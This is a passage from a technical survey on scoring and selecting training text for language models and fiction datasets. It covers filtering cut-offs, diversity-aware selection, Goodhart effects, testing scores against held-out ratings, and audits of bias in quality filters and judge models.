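*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering, weighting and labelling using the same scores. The data was recordings of people controlling robot arms, so the results may not carry over to text. No method was best for all three robot-control models in the study. One did best with labels, another did better with filtering or weighting, and the third did about equally well with labels and weighting.

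### When there is little text

The case against a strict cut-off is strongest when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful. Cui and colleagues trained models on mathematical text from only the top grade, the top two or the top three, with labels in every case. Including more grades helped, and helped more as training went on. The model trained on the top grade alone eventually got worse, probably because it had seen the same documents too often. The comparison excluded the two lowest grades, so it doesn't show that the worst text is worth keeping.

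Mohri and colleagues did test raw web text, but the training it needed to overtake filtered text grew quickly with the size of the collection. In a model with one billion parameters, raw text overtook one of the filtered versions after about one pass through 670 million tokens, but took about ten passes with 10 billion tokens. For a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that the crossover would take about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. Most developers therefore still have reason to filter, but they should loosen the cut-off as their computing grows. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, reports that the best selection widened from the top three of twenty quality tiers to the top six as training grew.

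Ten thousand stories is very little text for training a model. To teach a model to write fiction, it is probably better to discard the clearly bad stories and train on the rest with labels than to train on only the top 100, although the evidence for labels comes mostly from mathematics and code.

### How selection narrows a collection

Even a small bias has a large effect at the top of a ranking. Suppose half the stories are ghost stories and half are realist, and both kinds are equally good, but ghost stories score half a standard deviation lower.

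| Share kept | Ghost stories among those kept |
|---|---|
| Everything | 50% |
| Top 50% | 40% |
| Top 10% | 29% |
| Top 1% | 20% |

The same happens to topics and voices. When Wettig and colleagues used a writing-style score to sample a tenth of a set of web pages, they kept 14% of the pages about art and galleries but only 7% of those about cars. They kept 16% of the pages by travel writers and 8% of those by YouTubers. These gaps were far larger with a strict cut-off. In fiction, a score that favours polish could remove dialect, slang and chatty narrators.

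A selection can also become repetitive without any bias against a group. If a twist ending raises a story's score, 60 of the top 100 stories may have one, even if every score is accurate. Scoring each text separately can't prevent this, because whether a text is redundant depends on which others are selected.

### Selecting for quality and diversity together

DataMask, a method from Fan, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, scores whole sets of documents. For a set *U*, the value is

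f(U) = λ × quality(U) + (1 − λ) × diversity(U)

Quality is the average of the sum of three classifiers' scores, including those from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. In the final version, diversity is high when the documents' embeddings are dissimilar on average, and λ is 0.5.

No computer could try every possible set, so the method searches by trial and error. Each document gets a number that controls its chance of selection. The program draws 128 random sets, computes the value of each, and raises the numbers of documents that appeared in the better sets. It repeats this 10,000 times. Fan and colleagues first removed the lowest-scoring 40% to 50% of documents, because the diversity term had been letting in very bad text, which is often unlike everything else.

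They used DataMask to choose about a tenth of FineWeb, a web collection of 15 trillion tokens, and trained two models on each of several selections. The table gives averages over 12 tests.

| Selection from FineWeb | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 44.9 | 50.7 |
| Diversity only (removing near-duplicates in meaning) | 43.8 | 50.0 |
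| Quality only, FineWeb-Edu | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| Quality only, DCLM classifier | 46.9 | 52.2 |
| DataMask | 48.1 | 52.6 |

This comparison favours DataMask, which combines three quality scores while each rival uses one. In a fairer test with the smaller model, Fan and colleagues set λ to 1, so that only the same three quality scores determined the selection. Compared with that baseline, adding diversity still improved results with two of the three diversity measures and worsened them with the third.

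Much of the lead also comes from one test, TriviaQA, which asks for obscure facts. Without it, the smaller model's lead over the DCLM selection shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.5, and the larger model falls slightly behind (51.8 against 52.0). A more varied collection presumably contains more obscure facts, so the gain may be real but limited to questions about such facts. On HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, both DataMask models did worse than those trained on unfiltered text.

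For 10,000 stories, a simpler method is enough. Pick the story with the highest score, then repeatedly add the one with the highest

score − c × (similarity to the most similar story already chosen)

With *c* set to 1, a story that scores 2.0 but has a similarity of 0.9 to one already chosen drops to 1.1. A story that scores 1.7 with a similarity of 0.4 drops to 1.3, so it goes in first. Ordinary embeddings probably reflect subject more than voice, so a similarity measure based on them might treat two ghost stories in completely different voices as near-duplicates.

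### When the score becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. Mohri and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Leo Gao found that aggressive filtering can hurt a model's performance and suggested this law as the reason.

Stricter selection can lower average quality even if no writer reacts to the score. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 stories contain something that makes the scoring program fail and return the maximum score, and that these stories are of average quality. For the rest, score and quality correlate at .7. The faulty cases make up 5% of the top 1,000 but half of the top 100, so average quality is 1.18 in the top 1,000 and only 1.01 in the top 100. Reading the top-scoring stories before using them would catch most failures of this kind.

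Writers and websites may also adapt to the score. If a website pays by a judge model's rating, a writer can submit ten trivially different versions of a story and keep the one that rates highest. Even if all ten are equally good, the highest rating will on average be 1.54 standard deviations of random error above the typical one. A writer can exploit a bias more directly, by padding stories when the judge model overrates long ones. Some adaptation is harmless or useful, since a writer who fixes spelling mistakes to get a higher score has improved the story. The danger is that writers will add features that are correlated with quality in the original data but don't cause it.

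A builder can make the score harder to game by keeping the formula private, limiting how often anyone can submit the same story, and preferring votes and ratings from before the score existed. The builder can also leave one good signal out of the score, such as an editor's ratings of a random sample. If the scores of new stories keep rising while the editor's ratings stay flat, people are probably gaming the score.

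### Removing bad text or finding excellent text

A noisy score is much better at removing the worst stories than at finding the best ones. With a correlation of only .5, discarding the lower-scoring half removes about 94 of the 100 worst stories and loses only about 6 of the 100 best. Selecting the 100 highest-scoring stories would find 13 of the 100 best.

In practice the difference may be even larger, because many signals are more accurate at the bottom of the scale. A program can recognise spam or a broken page but not a great ending. Nait Saada and colleagues likewise conclude that classifier filters help by removing bad web text rather than by finding text that resembles the trusted set.

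The two jobs therefore need different budgets. For pretraining, a cheap score and a low cut-off may be enough. When the goal is to find a hundred excellent stories for fine-tuning, the cheap score should only produce a shortlist, from which good readers choose.

### Quotas and separate rankings for fiction

The most direct way to keep genres from disappearing is to rank the examples within each genre separately. *HERMES* (2026), a system for labelling web text, does this by keeping the top 30% of each small subject group. The resulting cut-offs sometimes differ greatly from the cut-off for the whole collection.

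Quotas let in weaker stories if one genre really is worse, but they lower the average score only slightly. In the ghost story example, if the gap of half a standard deviation is real, taking the top 1% of each genre lowers the average score of the selected stories from 2.74 to 2.67. If the gap is entirely bias, the quotas restore ghost stories from 20% of the selection to half. Taking the same percentage from each genre is therefore a good default when nobody knows whether the gap is real. It works less well for very small genres, where the best 1% may be a single story, and stories in every genre should still have to meet a minimum standard.

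A similar problem arises when groups of readers have different tastes. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, for example, the tastes of poets and students correlated at only about .24. Suppose a builder has equally reliable ratings from two such groups and wants to select 100 stories.

| Method | Average score from each group | Score from the group for its own 50 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 by the groups' combined score | 2.10 | No separate picks |
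| Top 50 from each group's own ranking | 1.79 | 2.89 |

The top of the combined ranking contains stories that both groups like fairly well. The top of each separate ranking contains stories that one group loves, but the other group finds many of them only a little better than average. The combined list is probably better for training a model meant to please most readers. Separate lists are better for a model that should be able to write both for poets and for a general audience, ideally with each story labelled by the group that favoured it.

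## Testing whether the score works

Four tests can show whether a quality score works. Roughly from cheapest to most expensive, they are comparing it with new human judgments, scoring pairs of texts that differ in only one respect, leaving out one signal at a time, and training models on the texts it selects. It makes sense to run the cheaper tests first. For example, a few dozen pairs that differ only in length will show whether the score mainly rewards length, without any model training.

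### Comparing the score with held-out judgments

Held-out judgments are ones not used to choose the signals or fit the weights. A builder with 10,000 stories might set aside 200 at random before starting and have editors rate them. All of an author's stories should be on the same side of the split, because otherwise the score may do well by reflecting who wrote a story instead of how good it is.

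Random error in the editors' ratings limits how strongly any score can correlate with them. Even a score identical to latent quality would correlate with the ratings only at the square root of their reliability. With a reliability of .50, this noise ceiling is √.50 = .71. Dividing a score's observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of what the correlation would be without the random error in the ratings. For a score that correlates with these ratings at .45, the estimate is .45 / √.50 = .64. The table shows how strongly the same score would correlate with more or less reliable ratings.

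| Reliability of the test ratings | Noise ceiling | Correlation that a score with a true value of .64 would show |
|---|---|---|
| .20 | .45 | .29 |
| .34 (one editor) | .58 | .37 |
| .50 | .71 | .45 |
| .80 (eight editors) | .89 | .57 |

Disagreement between editors also limits how often a score can match their choices in comparisons. Suppose two editors judge the same pairs of stories and agree on 62.5% of them. If each editor picks the better story with probability *p*, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so *p* is 75%. A score that always picked the better story would match one editor's choices only 75% of the time. A score that matches an editor's choices 65% of the time picks the better story in about 80% of pairs, because 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65. This is a rough estimate, since editors and scores both do better on pairs that differ a lot in quality.

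The correction removes only random error, so the corrected figure will be too high if the editors favour long stories and the score also rises with length. Running the same test on a trivial score, such as word count, gives a baseline for comparison. Before LitBench's pairs were balanced for length, always picking the longer story would have been right 65% of the time, so a score that was right 66% of the time would have been barely better than word count.

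Small tests are also imprecise. With 200 pairs, an observed 65% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 72%, and with 1,000 pairs the range is still 62% to 68%. Some of the pairs should come from around the cut-off, where decisions are hardest. Benchmarks such as WritingPreferenceBench leave out close calls, so they can't show how well the score works there.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

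A matched pair is two versions of the same text that differ only in length, topic or dialect. To test for length bias, an editor could pad 50 stories with description that adds nothing. If the padded versions score higher, the score has a length bias. To test for dialect bias, a writer who speaks the dialect could retell the same stories in it. Topic is the hardest to isolate because changing it, for example by replacing a ghost with a burglar, also changes other parts of the story.

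Matched pairs can reveal biases that comparing a model's scores with human ratings would miss. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used pairs of emails, each made up of a Japanese learner's original and a native speaker's rewrite with the same content. More than 1,500 Japanese people each read one email and rated its writer on a five-point scale. They rated the learners lower than the native speakers by 1.11 points for fluency, 0.57 for competence and intelligence, and 0.49 for warmth. Six judge models rated 145 pairs, and all six gave the learners lower scores on all three measures. A builder who checked only whether the models agreed with people would have mistaken this shared bias for accuracy.

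The rewriting may have changed tone or politeness as well as grammar. Lower marks for fluency are partly fair, since some learners' emails were probably harder to follow, but calling someone less intelligent for writing in a second language is harder to justify.

Judge models can also be biased in an unexpected direction. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that their scores for the same content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale depending on the language. Hindi and Hebrew received the highest scores, while Italian, French and Spanish received some of the lowest.

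### Leaving out one signal at a time

The next test is to rebuild the score without one signal, refit any learned weights, and repeat the comparison with held-out ratings. If accuracy barely falls, the signal may be useless, or another signal may contain the same information.

Suppose a score combines votes with two judge models. Each judge correlates with the editors' ratings at .50 and with the other judge at .90. Votes correlate with the editors' ratings at .40 and with each judge at .20. With the best weights, the results would be:

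| Signals in the score | Correlation with the editors' ratings |
|---|---|
| Votes and both judge models | .59 |
| Votes and one judge model | .59 |
| Both judge models | .51 |
| Votes | .40 |

Dropping either judge costs almost nothing, but dropping both costs a lot. Similar signals should therefore be left out together as well as separately.

This test can also show which signal causes a bias. If padded stories score higher, and the gap disappears when the builder removes votes, the bias probably comes from the votes. Reading the stories that enter or leave the top 100 is also useful, because a signal can change which stories rank highest without changing the overall correlation.

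### Training models on the selection

If the score is meant to measure usefulness for training, the decisive test is to train one model on the text it selects and another on a random selection, then compare them. Both selections should contain the same amount of text and come from the same pool, after junk and duplicates have been removed, so that gains from the cleaning aren't attributed to the score. A third model, trained on text selected by a simpler score such as one that weights all signals equally, shows whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. The larger Meta-rater experiments lacked this comparison.

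Much of this testing can use small models. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DCLM, compared ten ways of selecting data at several model sizes.

| Parameters in the model | GPU hours for one training run | Correlation with results at 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 26 | .84 |
| 1.4 billion | 240 | .96 |
| 2.8 billion | 740 | .98 |
| 6.9 billion | 3,700 | not applicable |

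A correlation of .84 is high enough to rule out poor methods, but two methods of similar quality could still be ranked in the wrong order. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't sufficiently explore how much results vary from run to run.

Scores vary between training runs, so each selection needs several runs with different seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. The seed should change both the model's starting parameters and the sample of text. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about the largest figure in GneissWeb. With one run of each of two selections, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.71 points, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. With three runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.41, and a one-point lead would be fairly good evidence. Those six runs would take about 156 GPU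 hours with the smallest model.

With only 10,000 stories, the builder could instead fine-tune one copy of an existing model on 1,000 selected stories and another on 1,000 random ones. Readers would then compare the two copies' stories without knowing which copy wrote which. Their judgments also have a noise ceiling.

### Human labels that did not predict better models

The four tests can disagree. In *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues tested whether filters that agree with people also select better training data. They drew 499 web documents at random from a pool that had already been through rule-based filters. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors labelled the documents good or bad, with three labels for each. They were told to judge how useful a document would be for training a language model, and were given a list of the tests the model should do well on. A noodle recipe was an example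 of a good document, and a page with phone numbers for a prayer line was a bad one.

The labellers agreed with each other 71% of the time. If they called about half the documents good, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about .42. All three gave the same label to 281 documents.

Li and colleagues then used AUC to measure how well each filter separated good documents from bad ones, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each filter's selection. AskLLM, which asks a language model whether a document is helpful, had an AUC of about .82, but the model trained on its selection averaged only about 28.5 across 22 tests. Models trained on the selections of several fastText filters averaged above 31. The best and worst fastText filters had almost the same AUC, about .73, though the resulting models differed in quality.

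Noise in the labels doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers also looked at the 281 unanimous documents and found no clear relationship on most tests. Agreement with people was weakly associated with better results on one set of questions and worse results on another.

They suggest that people may choose documents that are too alike, but they did not test this. AUC may also be part of the problem, because it depends on the whole ranking, while the filters kept only about the top 15%. A filter could have a high AUC because it recognises bad documents well, and still choose poorly among good ones.

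The result is easy to overstate, because AskLLM's selection still scored 28.6 in a related comparison, against 27.5 for text chosen without a quality classifier. The labellers were also guessing how useful a text would be, not judging how good it was. If the goal is stories that readers admire, readers' judgments are the criterion, even when a model's test results point the other way.

### Better benchmarks without closer resemblance

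*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple, shows a different conflict. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web text that classifiers had selected for its resemblance to one of five reference sets. Stricter filters generally raised the models' accuracy on school science questions. The models should also have become better at predicting the reference set if the selected text was getting closer to it. But with four of the five sets, they improved at first and then got worse as the filters became stricter. With two of them, the strictest filters made models worse at predicting the reference set than a model trained on unfiltered text.

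The reason lies in what the classifier learns. For an ideal classifier,

score = p_reference / (p_reference + p_web)

where the two *p*s are how common a kind of text is in the reference set and on the web. Suppose news reports make up 20% of the reference set and 10% of the web, while textbook passages make up 5% and 0.5%. News then scores 0.20 / 0.30 = .67 and textbook passages score 0.05 / 0.055 = .91. A strict cut-off keeps the textbook passages and drops the news, although news is four times as common in the reference set. A model trained on the result will be worse at predicting news.

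Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing a reference set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also closer to the science questions. Fine-tuning a larger model on that tenth alone improved its answers, while fine-tuning on the whole reference set did not. In effect, the classifier was filtering the reference set as well as the web, and the text it favored happened to suit the benchmark.

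They also propose their own test of whether one dataset is cleaner than another:

loss on dirty text after training on clean text ≤ loss on dirty text after training on dirty text

This is a demanding standard, because the model trained on dirty text was trained on exactly the kind of text in the test. Nait Saada and colleagues tried it out by shuffling the words in a varying share of documents. Training on text with fewer shuffled documents mostly helped models predict text with more of them, except when none of the training text was shuffled. Text selected by classifiers showed no such pattern, so they conclude that the classifiers measure something closer to similarity of style or subject than to quality. Results from small models carried over fairly well to larger ones, which reduces the compute the test needs.

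A filter that fails this test can still be useful, since the classifiers did improve benchmark results. A literary score might also fail for a harmless reason, because a model trained on excellent stories may be bad at predicting clumsy ones. The test is better suited to filters for damaged text. For fiction, it is more useful to measure how well a model predicts each kind of admired story separately, because an average may not show that the selection has dropped one kind.

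### Whose writing the score marks down

An audit by group compares how writing by different groups of people scores. A gap between groups may come from bias, a real difference in quality, or another difference between the groups, such as the length of their writing.

In an early audit in 2022, Gururangan and colleagues ran their rebuilt GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small. Doubling local home values was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the average score, and a fully rural county scored about seven points below a fully urban one. The articles had not been rated for quality, so the audit can't rule out that better-funded newspapers were also better written. But some score differences clearly had nothing to do with merit.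 Among opinion pieces, using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points.

Other differences between groups can be larger than the one an audit is meant to measure. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) matched pages from 10.3 million websites with their creators' self-descriptions. One common set of rules removed 31% of pages from creators in Eastern Asia and 26% from those in Northern Europe. But it removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and only 16% of counsellors', perhaps because the designers' sites contain more product lists and pictures. A regional gap could therefore partly reflect what people in each region use websites for.

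*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on web text in African American Language and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. However, those texts were shorter on average, and a program had labeled them as African American Language. When native speakers checked a sample from another web collection, they found features of the dialect in only 23% to 31% of the texts the program was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names, which a filter might rightly remove. The result is a good reason to test filters on dialect, but it doesn't reliably measure how biased they are.

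Comparing texts of equal quality is better, if the quality ratings are precise enough. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, had a fine-tuned model mark 12,100 English essays by speakers of 11 other languages. Examiners had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model gave higher marks to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian ones. But the bands are wide (the medium one runs from 2.5 to 3.5 on a five-point scale), so essays in the same band can differ in quality. Examiners put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band and only 17% of Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' essays in the medium band may also have been better, and part of the gap in marks could reflect quality rather than bias.

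Random error in the ratings has the same effect. If two groups differ in true quality by 0.5 standard deviations and the ratings have a reliability of .80 within each group, texts with equal ratings still differ in true quality by (1 − 0.80) × 0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations on average, so a fair score would show that gap.

Matched pairs avoid this problem. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared 1,813 American words and spellings with their British equivalents. The British forms were harder for all ten models tested to predict in the same contexts, even when both forms had the same number of tokens. The American forms were more common in all six training collections examined, which probably explains the difference. A filter based on perplexity could therefore slightly disadvantage British writers.

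*propella-1* (2026) found that the same web pipeline produced text of quite different quality across six European languages, and warns that a single cut-off may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that classifiers derived from English ones did as well as classifiers built for the other languages and showed no bias towards English. But scores shifted for languages outside the training data, which also favours a separate cut-off for each language.

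Filters can also remove writing about a group, whoever wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found that several filters for offensive text flagged mentions of transgender people unusually often. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they reviewed, though the sample deliberately included many cases on which the filters disagreed.

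An audit of the 10,000 stories could start by comparing the share of each group's stories that the score selects. If one group's share is low, readers who know its dialect or literary tradition should rate some of its rejected stories alongside accepted stories from other groups, without seeing the scores. If the original editors did this rating, they would miss any bias they share with the score.

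### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The score agrees poorly with raters, who also disagree with each other | Random error in the test ratings | Divide by the noise ceiling, or collect more ratings per story |
| The score agrees well with raters, but padded or dialect versions get different scores | A bias that the raters share | Leave out signals to find the source, and recruit different raters |
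| Leaving out any one signal changes nothing | Several signals contain the same information | Leave out whole groups of similar signals |
| Raters like the selected texts, but models trained on them do no better | Too little variety, or a criterion that differs from the raters' | Try a looser cut-off and compare the variety of the selections |
| Benchmarks improve, but the model predicts admired texts worse | The filter has dropped some kinds of admired text | Measure the loss for each kind separately |
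| The winning selection changes from run to run | Chance variation in training | Train with more seeds |
| The score selects few texts by one group | Bias, a real difference, or a feature such as length | Use matched pairs and raters who know that group's writing |
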